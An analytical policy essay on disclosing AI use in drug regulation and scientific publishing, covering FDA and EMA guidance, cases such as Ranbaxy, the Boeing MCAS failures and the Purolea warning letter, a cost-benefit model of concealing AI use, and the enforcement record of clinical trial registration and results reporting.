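In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly issued ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about medicines. Most of the principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) are general, such as following a risk-based approach. The sixth is more useful for disclosure because it calls on companies to document where data came from, how they processed it and what analytical decisions they made, in enough detail for someone else to trace and verify. Such documentation would cover the dropped patients. But the principles are a foundation for later rules and carry no penalties.

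In July 2025, the European Commission also opened a consultation on Annex 22, a new part of its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines for drug factories. As PharmTech (2026) explains, the draft covers only AI models that are static (they do not change during use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output). It excludes generative AI and large language models, which "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers could still use them for less critical work if qualified staff checked the results.

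One reason for the exclusion is that a manufacturer can test a fixed, deterministic model once and expect it to treat identical vials the same way, whereas a chatbot might approve a batch and later reject the same one. A ban also spares inspectors from judging how well someone supervised the chatbot. But many respondents to the consultation wanted to use generative AI, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* shows the agency reconsidering the draft with outside experts in the summer of 2026. EMA (2026) expects to publish the annex in early 2027.

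If the ban is dropped, inspectors will depend more on records. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes two linked revisions that would tighten the rules on documentation, electronic signatures and audit trails, which are automatic logs of changes to a record.

### When an AI system drafts the submission

The FDA's draft guidance does not cover the use of AI in drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", including writing a regulatory submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

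Leaving out discovery makes sense for the FDA's purposes, because a company has to test a molecule in animals and people no matter how it found it, and the FDA can judge those tests on their merits. A company might therefore not have to tell the FDA that its AI system proposed a molecule, even if it had to tell the patent office who invented it. But the guidance applies if the company later cites the system's prediction that the molecule won't harm the liver as a reason to skip an animal study, because the prediction is then evidence about safety.

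The exclusion for drafting is harder to apply, because a company has to decide in advance whether the drafting could affect safety. The exclusion clearly covers using an AI system only to correct the grammar of a finished toxicology summary. But a system that chose which findings to include may have left out the one study in which a low dose damaged the kidneys, and FDA reviewers use such summaries to judge whether a starting dose is safe for the first human volunteers. The guidance is better read as covering AI selection of findings, since the system has produced information that supports a decision about safety. The FDA has not settled the point, however, and its only advice for uncertain cases is to ask early.

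A workable rule would require a company to disclose its use of AI wherever an undetected error could change what a reviewer believes about the drug. The company would disclose that an AI system had selected findings, calculated a figure or written the explanation of an unexpected death, and describe how a person had checked the result. It would not have to disclose AI translation or formatting unless the text contained dosing instructions or something equally sensitive. No general FDA rule currently requires these disclosures.

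### What stands behind the signature

Every application for a new drug includes a signed certification that the company has reviewed the data and that, to the best of the signer's knowledge, they are true and accurate. If the signer is based abroad, someone with a US address must countersign, much as foreign patent applicants now need a practitioner registered with the patent office.

The application form warns signers about section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, even when not under oath. The maximum penalty is normally five years in prison. A statement is material if it could naturally influence the agency's decision, even if it didn't, so prosecutors face a lower threshold than the but-for test that *Therasense* set for patents.

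The statute also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but silence is much harder to prosecute than a lie. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned convictions for concealment because the defendant had no clear legal duty to disclose what he left out. A company that omits a chatbot's role in drafting its toxicology summary is therefore probably safe from prosecution. But if an FDA reviewer asked and the company falsely replied that its toxicologists had written every word, it could be committing a crime.

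A signed statement is easier to check when the original records survive. FDA regulations require drug factories to keep complete laboratory data. Electronic systems must keep a time-stamped audit trail showing who created, changed or deleted a record, and a correction must not hide the original entry. These rules predate chatbots and cover what happens inside the company's own systems. An audit trail can show when an analyst changed a result, but not that the analyst had pasted the data into an outside chatbot and taken its advice.

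Records can also be false from the start, so inspectors talk to the people who made them. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes a factory microbiologist who had documented routine samples but admitted under questioning that nobody had ever taken them. In April 2026, the FDA placed all drugs from the factory on an import alert, which lets officials stop them at the border.

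The FDA's clearest action so far on unchecked AI work is *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. This case, too, began with a conversation, in which the company told investigators that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The company had also sold drugs without validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. It said the AI agent had never told it about this requirement.

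The FDA treated the failure to review the documents as a violation of the existing rule that a factory's quality unit must approve its procedures. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in that unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this purpose. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer, Kalie Richardson, who thought the agency objected because nobody had reviewed the documents and nobody at the company knew enough to notice the mistakes. She did not think it objected to drafting documents with AI.

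According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, and a compliance consultant considered it the first to describe in detail how such tools can fail in quality systems. The letter is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a large company. Investigators also found insects and filth in the factory, and the firm had not tested its products for harmful microbes, so it would have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. Lawyers at other companies may also see a risk in disclosing AI use, since this company was candid about it and the agency gave that use its own heading in a public letter.

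### Ranbaxy and the power to stop reviewing

The FDA's Application Integrity Policy is a stronger threat than a warning letter. The agency adopted it in 1991, after investigators found that some generic drug companies had bribed FDA staff or submitted a brand-name drug for testing as if it were their own. When the FDA finds that a company has made untrue statements of material fact, it can stop the scientific review of the company's applications. To restart the review, the company must cooperate with the investigation, identify the people responsible and remove them from positions of authority over the data, bring in outside auditors, and commit to a plan to prevent a repeat.

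The policy can apply to a company that has not lied, because the FDA also counts data made unreliable by a pattern of errors, including errors caused by incompetence or negligence. A company that repeatedly filed AI-written summaries full of unchecked mistakes could therefore lose its place in the queue even if prosecutors could not prove intent to deceive.

Ranbaxy, an Indian company that was one of the world's largest generic drug makers, is the best-known case. In 2004 its head of research asked a manager, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data behind the company's applications around the world. Thakur found that the company had invented much of it. He resigned and contacted the FDA in 2005.

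Some of the false statements were about stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts on the shelf. A laboratory stores samples at a set temperature and tests them at intervals, often three months apart. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests on the same day or a few days apart, but reported to the FDA that it had run them on schedule. It also kept samples in a refrigerator, where drugs deteriorate more slowly. A reviewer with only the application would have seen a plausible table of dates and results.

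In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from two Ranbaxy factories. In February 2009 it applied the Application Integrity Policy to applications that relied on data from one of the factories, in Paonta Sahib. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 to seven felonies, four of them for false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Thakur received about $48 million of this as a whistleblower. Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

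Unlike a fine, halting review costs a company more the more drugs it hopes to sell. A generic manufacturer that loses a year can lose most of the profit on a product. But the FDA took about three and a half years from Thakur's first contact to invoke the policy, and a halt can delay drugs that patients need. The agency can make exceptions, and it did not freeze everything Ranbaxy made. In November 2011 it approved the company's generic version of Lipitor, a widely used cholesterol drug, for production at a factory in New Jersey.

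### What Boeing told one FAA office and not another

An aircraft manufacturer, like the operator of a nuclear plant, knows far more about its design than the regulator does. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail without a pilot's command.

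In the original design, MCAS could act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, such as those shortly after takeoff, and raised the limit on each movement of the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

According to the statement of facts Boeing later accepted in its settlement with prosecutors, the company told the FAA staff judging the plane's airworthiness about the extension of MCAS, but not the separate FAA group deciding how much training pilots would need. That group believed MCAS operated only in rare conditions and agreed to leave it out of its report on training, so the manuals that airlines and pilots received did not explain it.

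Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, Mark Forkner, learned of the change in November 2016 while using a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct the mistake, and two months later he reminded the FAA to delete the reference to MCAS, describing it as "way outside the normal operating envelope". Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

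On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Delegated review might have caught the problem earlier. The FAA lets qualified Boeing employees check parts of a design on its behalf, and it had delegated much of the work on MCAS to them. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Boeing had also spread its description of the system over several documents, so no reviewer saw it assessed as a whole.

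The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation showed that Boeing employees who represented the FAA could be close to the work and still not be candid with the agency. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four of the FAA's representatives, who depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions, knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

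The criminal case ended without a conviction. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance. A Justice Department official said employees had chosen "the path of profit over candor". In 2022 a jury quickly acquitted Forkner, whose lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that the government had made him a scapegoat.

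The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. The department and Boeing then negotiated a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion, without a guilty plea. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge at the government's request, but said the new agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable.

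By then, Congress had changed the disclosure rules through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. An applicant seeking approval for a large airliner must give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change the plane's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. The applicant must also disclose any failure it expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results, and any handling problem it has corrected with software. If it later changes the design or discovers something that would materially alter these disclosures, it must tell the FAA.

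MCAS would have fallen into the first category regardless of how important Forkner or anyone else thought it was. This improves on a general duty to report what is material, because the engineer only has to recognise what the system does. The duty to report changes matters just as much, since Boeing's original description of MCAS was accurate when written. The act also requires manufacturers to describe such systems in crew manuals. A company that knowingly withholds the information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the price of an airliner.

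### Which parts have changed behaviour

The evidence is best for inspections, particularly unannounced ones. The Government Accountability Office has repeatedly pointed out that the FDA usually gives foreign factories advance notice of inspections, sometimes as much as 12 weeks. In 2014 the agency began testing inspections with little or no notice in India. The journalist Katherine Eban, whose book *Bottle of Lies* (2019) is about Ranbaxy, reported that the share of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%. Factories had evidently been cleaning up before inspectors arrived. The result shows that surprise inspections uncover more violations, but the trial ended in 2015, too soon to show whether factories became more honest.

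Required records gave investigators the dates that exposed Ranbaxy's stability tests, but people sometimes fail to make them. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. Boeing's procedures required workers to document the panel's removal, but federal investigators found that nobody had done so.

Large penalties did not reliably reform the companies that paid them. In January 2014, eight months after Ranbaxy's guilty plea, the FDA banned drug ingredients from another of the company's factories, at Toansa, where staff had retested failed samples until they got acceptable results. Boeing also breached its 2021 agreement. The penalties may still have frightened other companies into better behaviour, which is the main argument for them. Nobody has measured that effect for the Application Integrity Policy, and measuring it would be difficult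 because the FDA has used the policy rarely and mostly against companies with many other problems.

There is even less evidence about signatures and the false-statements statute. Ranbaxy's staff signed false reports for years, and the threat of prison did not make Forkner correct what he had told the FAA. But these are cases where the threat failed, and no record shows when an engineer corrects a form because of the warning printed on it.

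The 2020 aviation law can't be judged yet because it is too recent and its effects are too hard to separate from those of other changes. The FAA took back some of the work it had delegated, and Boeing was under intense scrutiny regardless of the law. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing employees still hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation, and that managers could still influence the pay of those who acted for the FAA. A fair test would compare what manufacturers told the FAA about flight-control software before and after 2020, but most of those files are confidential.

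## Why people conceal AI use and what would change the calculation

A severe penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught and the likely loss is greater than what they would lose by being honest. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968, and the same reasoning applies to an author deciding whether to disclose that an AI agent ran the experiments.

### When concealment pays

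Let *d* be an author's loss from disclosing AI use, *p* the chance that someone detects the concealment and acts on it, and *F* the author's loss if they do. An author who cares only about these losses conceals when *d* is greater than *pF*, that is, when *p* is less than *d*/*F*.

ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions in 2026, according to Leysen and colleagues. Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers an author's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, to 22.4%, and that the conference rejects the paper of anyone it catches concealing it. Then the loss from disclosing, *d*, is 5 points, and the loss from being caught, *F*, is 27.4 points. Concealing gives the author a better chance of acceptance unless the probability of being caught, *p*, is above 5/27.4, or about 18%.

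The detector that Nakajima and Mizuno tested caught about 20% of the abstracts rewritten by the newest model in their study. That rate would be only just high enough to deter an author who used that model, and only if the conference acted on every flag. Using AI for analysis leaves so few traces that the chance of being caught is close to zero, so authors have a reason to conceal it even if disclosure would do them very little harm.

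People have the least incentive to disclose AI use where a rule forbids it altogether. Admitting it then brings the same consequences as being caught, so someone who has already broken the rule gains nothing by disclosing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes this point about peer reviewers, who cannot report their AI use to a journal that prohibits it.

### Audits, bans and safe harbours

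A conference could raise *p* by asking a random sample of authors for their project files. If such an audit uncovers concealed AI use four times out of five, the conference has to audit about 23% of papers to bring *p* above 18%. For ICLR 2026, which received 19,525 submissions, that would mean about 4,450 audits. Auditing the same share of only the accepted papers would take about 1,200 audits and deter authors equally well, because a concealer whose paper is rejected anyway has no acceptance to lose. Rewards for whistleblowers would also raise *p*, since coauthors often know what the AI did.

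A longer ban raises *F*. If an author caught concealing also loses the chance to submit four more papers with the same prospects, *F* grows fivefold to 137 points, and *p* needs to be only about 4%. But if the conference wrongly convicts 1% of honest authors, each honest author loses 1.4 points on average. Severe penalties also make organisers and judges demand more proof, as the court did in *Therasense*, which lowers *p*.

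Reducing *d* from 5 points to 1 has the same effect on the threshold as that fivefold penalty, and it doesn't hurt anyone falsely accused. One way is to hide the disclosure from whoever rates the paper. Leysen and colleagues suggest this for AI reviewers, and Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help during review, because they can reveal that an author is not a native speaker. This works for editing but not for a hazard analysis, where the reviewer needs to know what the AI did in order to check it.

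The alternative is a safe harbour, in which reviewers see the disclosure but may not reject the work merely because AI was involved. Of the organisations examined in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, only Wiley states directly that disclosed AI use in preparing a manuscript is not grounds for rejection, and none offers an appeal procedure specific to AI. Matsubara (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals do not explain clearly how they evaluate disclosures, so authors have to guess.

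A safe harbour can also cover people who concealed AI use and now regret it. Without one, they lose the full 27.4 points whether they confess or are caught, so they have no selfish reason to confess. If they would lose only 5 points by confessing, confessing is in their interest once they think *p*, the chance of being caught, is above 18%.

The offer should close before the conference announces whom it will audit. Suppose it stays open longer, and half of the people who would be caught hear about an audit early enough to confess and lose only 5 points. The average loss then falls from 27.4 to 16.2 points, and the threshold rises from 18% to 31%. With *p* at 25%, an author would now do better to conceal first and confess if an audit looks likely.

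### What honesty costs

The 5 points in this example are invented, but several experiments have tried to measure the penalty for disclosure. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments, and in each one participants trusted people who disclosed AI use less than people who did not. According to a university news release, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when people said that the AI had only proofread or that a person had reviewed its output.

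Participants trusted a person even less when a third party exposed that person's AI use, so *F* includes damage to reputation as well as any formal penalty. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy, since people still expect human effort in writing and thinking and see work done with AI as less proper.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *LLM or Human?*. They showed 69 readers with a background in machine learning or related work three kinds of abstract: written by people, written by people and edited by an AI model, or generated entirely by the model. They told some readers which kind they were reading and asked the others to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in AI-edited abstracts was 0.28 among those who guessed and 0.83 among those who were told. For human-written abstracts it was 0.38 and 0.78. Trust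 in fully generated abstracts barely differed between the two groups, at 0.51 and 0.54.

Schilke and Reimann compared people who disclosed AI use with people who did not, whereas Akpinar and colleagues compared disclosure with a guessing task that made readers suspicious of everything. Human-written abstracts also gained from a label, so some of the benefit probably came from ending readers' uncertainty. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when participants already knew about the AI.

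The effect of disclosure also depends on what people are judging and what the AI did. Participants in the trust experiments judged a person or a firm, often one they expected to do the work personally, while Akpinar's readers judged a text and had all used language models. Disclosure helped most when the AI had edited the text and hardly at all when it had generated the whole text. Leysen and colleagues cite other experiments in which readers also discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which varied the detail of the disclosure and the AI's role in news articles, likewise found that not every disclosure reduced trust.

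Akpinar's result is the weaker of the two because the sample was small and the researchers tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether informed readers differed from those who guessed. But the study's setting may be closer to scientific publishing in 2026, where readers already suspect AI editing in most papers.

Authors care more about acceptance than about trust ratings. Leysen and colleagues gave 150 ICLR submissions to six AI reviewers, changing only the AI-use statement. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings compared with stating that no AI was used. When told that an agent had planned and run the experiments, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. In a simulated conference, the lower ratings led these three to reject between 8% and 18% of the papers they would otherwise have accepted, in addition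 to those lost to inconsistent reviewing.

That share is also the threshold for *p*, because *d*/*F* is the fraction of an author's chances that disclosure removes. The invented 5 points are therefore close to the largest penalty in the simulation. Human reviewers may react differently, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

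The simulation also assumed that only one author disclosed using an agent. If every author did so and lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same. The first people to disclose agentic work may therefore face a penalty that later ones avoid.

### The reasons researchers give

Surveys suggest that many authors never make this calculation. In *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, only 12 of the 75 researchers who had not disclosed their AI use said they worried about how others would see it. Far more thought that disclosure was unnecessary (42) or that their use was too minor, and 14 were unsure how or where to disclose. Respondents could choose several reasons.

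Avi Staiman, who owns an author services company, gives a different account in a January 2026 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog. He has trained more than 30,000 researchers to use AI and says they stay silent mainly out of fear, because one hostile editor or reviewer can get a paper rejected. His company also gets a growing number of requests to remove signs of AI from texts. His evidence is anecdotal and comes partly from people with something to hide. Both accounts could be right, since an author who fears a reviewer's reaction has a good reason to decide that the AI's help was minor.

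Many researchers would conceal more than minor help from AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done so but were willing to.

People also overestimate how open they are about using AI, or define openness loosely. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports a Springer Nature survey in which 70% of respondents in medicine said they always disclosed AI use. Yet authors disclosed it in only 5.7% of submissions to BMJ journals in 2024. If authors had used AI on even a quarter of those manuscripts and disclosed it in 70% of those cases, the figure would have been 17.5%. The survey is more recent than the BMJ data and covers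 different people, but many respondents probably counted only the uses they thought worth reporting.

Readers and writers disagree about which uses of AI need to be disclosed. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, presented 727 people with invented cases of AI-assisted writing. Those who took the reader's perspective thought disclosure more necessary than those who took the writer's. Participants also thought it more necessary when the AI's contribution was irreplaceable or had gone directly into the text. The effort of writing made no significant difference.

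A heavier penalty does little to increase disclosure by authors who sincerely believe they have nothing to report, but a better form might. Ahmetoglu and colleagues had 31 academics write a disclosure with and without a form that asked about each kind of AI use. The statements written with the form were more complete. Participants worried about how readers would react, but using the form did not make them less comfortable with what they had disclosed.

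The calculation also leaves out honesty and custom. It predicts that nobody would disclose AI analysis when the chance of detection is close to zero and disclosure has any downside. Yet more than a third of the mathematics preprints in De Bie's sample reported using AI for the mathematics itself. Their authors may have wanted to tell the truth, or may have seen colleagues disclose.

### What readers infer from silence

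Economic theory offers a reason to expect disclosure even without penalties. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that silence can "unravel" when buyers know that a seller is holding back information. Suppose five authors have papers that readers would rate 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 if they knew exactly what the AI had done. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, which is 3. The author with the best paper gains by disclosing, which lowers the average for the other four to 2.5. The author with the second-best paper then gains by disclosing too, and this continues until only the author with the worst paper is silent, so readers can safely assume the worst about any paper without a disclosure.

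Voluntary disclosure works only if the statements are truthful or checkable, making them is no burden, and readers know that the people making them have the information. Readers also have to draw the right conclusion from silence. AI disclosure fails most of these conditions. Anyone can write that AI played no part in the ideas or experiments, as 95 ICLR submissions did in identical words. An author who says nothing may simply not have known the rule.

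Readers are often too trusting even when the other conditions hold. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1, but players withheld low numbers, and many of their partners guessed too high when they did. The guesses improved when partners learned the true number after every round, but readers of scientific papers almost never get that kind of feedback.

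Cinema audiences seem to make the same mistake. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied 1,303 films and found that withholding a film from critics before its release raised its US box office by 10% to 30%, apparently because some moviegoers did not consider why there were no reviews.

When disclosure is optional, a missing statement about AI use could be an oversight. Requiring an answer removes some of this ambiguity, because an author who ticks "no AI used" has made a statement that can be false. Leysen and colleagues report that ICLR made its AI section mandatory for 2027. But the BMJ Group also required an answer, and its low disclosure rate suggests that a mandatory question is not enough when authors don't expect anyone to check.

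### Signatures and warnings that did not work as hoped

For several years, organisations thought they could make such answers more honest at almost no cost. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed at the top, before answering, instead of at the bottom. One of their three studies used data from a car insurer. Customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, which could raise their premiums.

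In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments with nearly 6,000 participants and found no effect. The following year, the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For example, the reported mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, unlike real driving distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September. A signature still identifies who is responsible for a statement, but there is no good evidence that signing at the top of the page makes the statement more truthful.

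Disclosure can also make people behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more when participants estimated high suggested about $20 if the conflict of interest was hidden and about $24 if it was disclosed. Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, and their estimates were worse than those of participants who didn't know about it.

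The researchers thought that advisers might exaggerate because they expected people to discount their advice, or might feel free to mislead people who had been warned. Disclosing AI use could have a similar effect if an engineer who has written "an AI agent prepared parts of this analysis" feels less responsible for checking it. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI, and the comparison is imperfect because the advisers earned money by misleading people and most engineers do not.

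The effect can also reverse when people can avoid what they would have to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest rejected it more often if they would have to disclose it. Engineers usually have a similar choice. If they must list on a form which of the AI's assumptions nobody checked, they have a reason to check them before signing.

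## Which enforcement methods have produced honest reporting in older disclosure systems

Most rules on disclosing AI involvement date from 2023 or later, too recently for anyone to have measured what makes people obey them in the long run. Older disclosure systems in medicine, aviation and government funding have run for more than a decade, and they rely on four kinds of pressure: journals reject papers that break the rules, outside data expose omissions, regulators are lenient with people who admit violations, and the government pays people who report fraud.

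### Journals that refused unregistered trials

A company that runs five trials of a drug and publishes only the one that worked can make a useless drug look effective. Registration makes this harder. Before enrolling the first patient, researchers enter the trial in a public database and state what they intend to measure, so readers can later notice that a trial was never published or that its main outcome changed.

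A 1997 US law required registration only for certain trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. In 2004 the ICMJE, the committee of medical editors that later wrote guidelines on AI, announced that its member journals would stop considering unregistered trials. Researchers starting a trial after 1 July 2005 had to register it before enrolling anyone, and those with a trial already under way had until 13 September.

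*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the main American registry before and after the 13 September deadline. The number of registered studies rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, and most of the new entries arrived in the weeks around the deadline. Universities, foundations and similar organisations had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October.

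Scandals over undisclosed risks of the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx also put pressure on researchers that year by making secrecy about trials unpopular. But public anger would not explain why registrations peaked at the editors' deadline, and companies also registered many trials that the legal duty didn't cover. Zarin and colleagues found that the number of these trials rose from 77 to 1,348. Registrations in Japan peaked in the same month, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, then fell to fewer than 40 a month for about two and a half years. The fall suggests that much of the September rush was a backlog of trials already under way, so the 73% overstates the lasting change.

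Some companies registered their trials but revealed very little. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 drug trials had a vague entry, such as "investigational drug", instead of the treatment's name. The ICMJE (2005) then warned that its editors would treat uninformative entries as inadequate registration, and by October only one of Merck's 184 records was still vague. Companies disclosed less where the registry let them leave a field blank. They did not name a main outcome for 24% of the 2,670 trials they registered between May and October.

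The requirement to register clinical trials has worked best at journals that check for registration. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* looked at trials published in November 2010. In member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, 38 of 39 reports gave a registration number, compared with 95 of 190 in journals that only said they followed the committee's rules. Careful researchers may prefer stricter journals, which would explain part of the gap. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* cites a study of trials published in 2016 and 2017 in fields the US reporting law does not cover, such as surgery and rehabilitation. Between 43% and 55% of those trials had never been registered.

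Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials that had broken the rule on prospective registration and were submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 155 were eventually published, all but one in other journals. Ninety-six appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations, and only 24 of the 155 papers openly acknowledged the breach.

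From 2021, *The BMJ* also asked authors whether they had registered their trial in advance. Seventy-two authors who had registered late answered the question, and 60 of them wrongly said yes. Some probably misunderstood the question, since US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. But the typical delay in the study was about six months. Anyone could have checked the answers by comparing the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled.

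That result is discouraging for AI disclosure, because editors have no public database that shows whether an AI agent chose the statistical model. A journal that wants to copy the 2005 rule should make acceptance depend on something it can inspect, such as a dated record of the AI's work, and not just a ticked box. It would also need other journals to adopt the rule. Otherwise authors who refuse will publish elsewhere about a year later, as happened with most of the trials that *The BMJ* turned away.

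### Fines that the FDA never imposed

A 2007 US law also requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Since regulations clarified the duty in 2017, the FDA has been able to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with missing results, which on paper is a much harsher penalty than a rejected manuscript.

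DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of the trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. The rate of timely reporting had been flat since July 2018 and was lowest for trials run by the US government, at 31.4%. The FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then, but the researchers could find no record that it had imposed any.

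The FDA has still not collected a fine for breaking clinical trial reporting rules. The maximum fine has risen with inflation to $14,724 per trial per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. Over a year, that would come to about $5.4 million. In Becker's calculation, *F* is therefore very large, but *p*, the chance of paying it, has so far been zero. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the FDA cited its discretion when it rejected a petition asking it to impose fines, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

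*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counted only 232 preliminary notices from the FDA since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In March 2026 the agency emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It estimated that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the site. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent further letters in October to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex.

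Reporting has improved somewhat without fines. DeVito and colleagues' figures for 2019 imply that 36% of trials were missing results, whereas an independent tracker cited in TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* puts the share at 21.5%. Part of that improvement comes from how the share is calculated, because an old trial counts as reported however late its results arrive. Fewer trials pass the stricter test of reporting on time. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* notes that only about half of NIH-funded trials met their deadlines between 2019 and 2022. Europe has a similar problem, with half of medicine trials breaking its new law, according to a study described by Bruckner (2026) in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*.

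Deliberate concealment is only one cause of late or missing trial results. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad results, but Wicks and Clissold, who advise such companies, more often see missed deadlines, staff departures and confusion over who was responsible. The figures from DeVito and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well. Sponsors with the most registered trials, which tend to have staff for reporting, had about twelve times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time.

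The FDA is also reluctant to act because it must first gather evidence, sometimes from confidential files, that the law covers the particular trial. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, estimate that the law covers fewer than 15% of recently registered studies. They also say that notices have been "very effective" for the trials that receive them. Several of them worked at the FDA, so they were judging their own programme, but the claim is plausible because a sponsor who receives a letter about a named trial knows that somebody has noticed.

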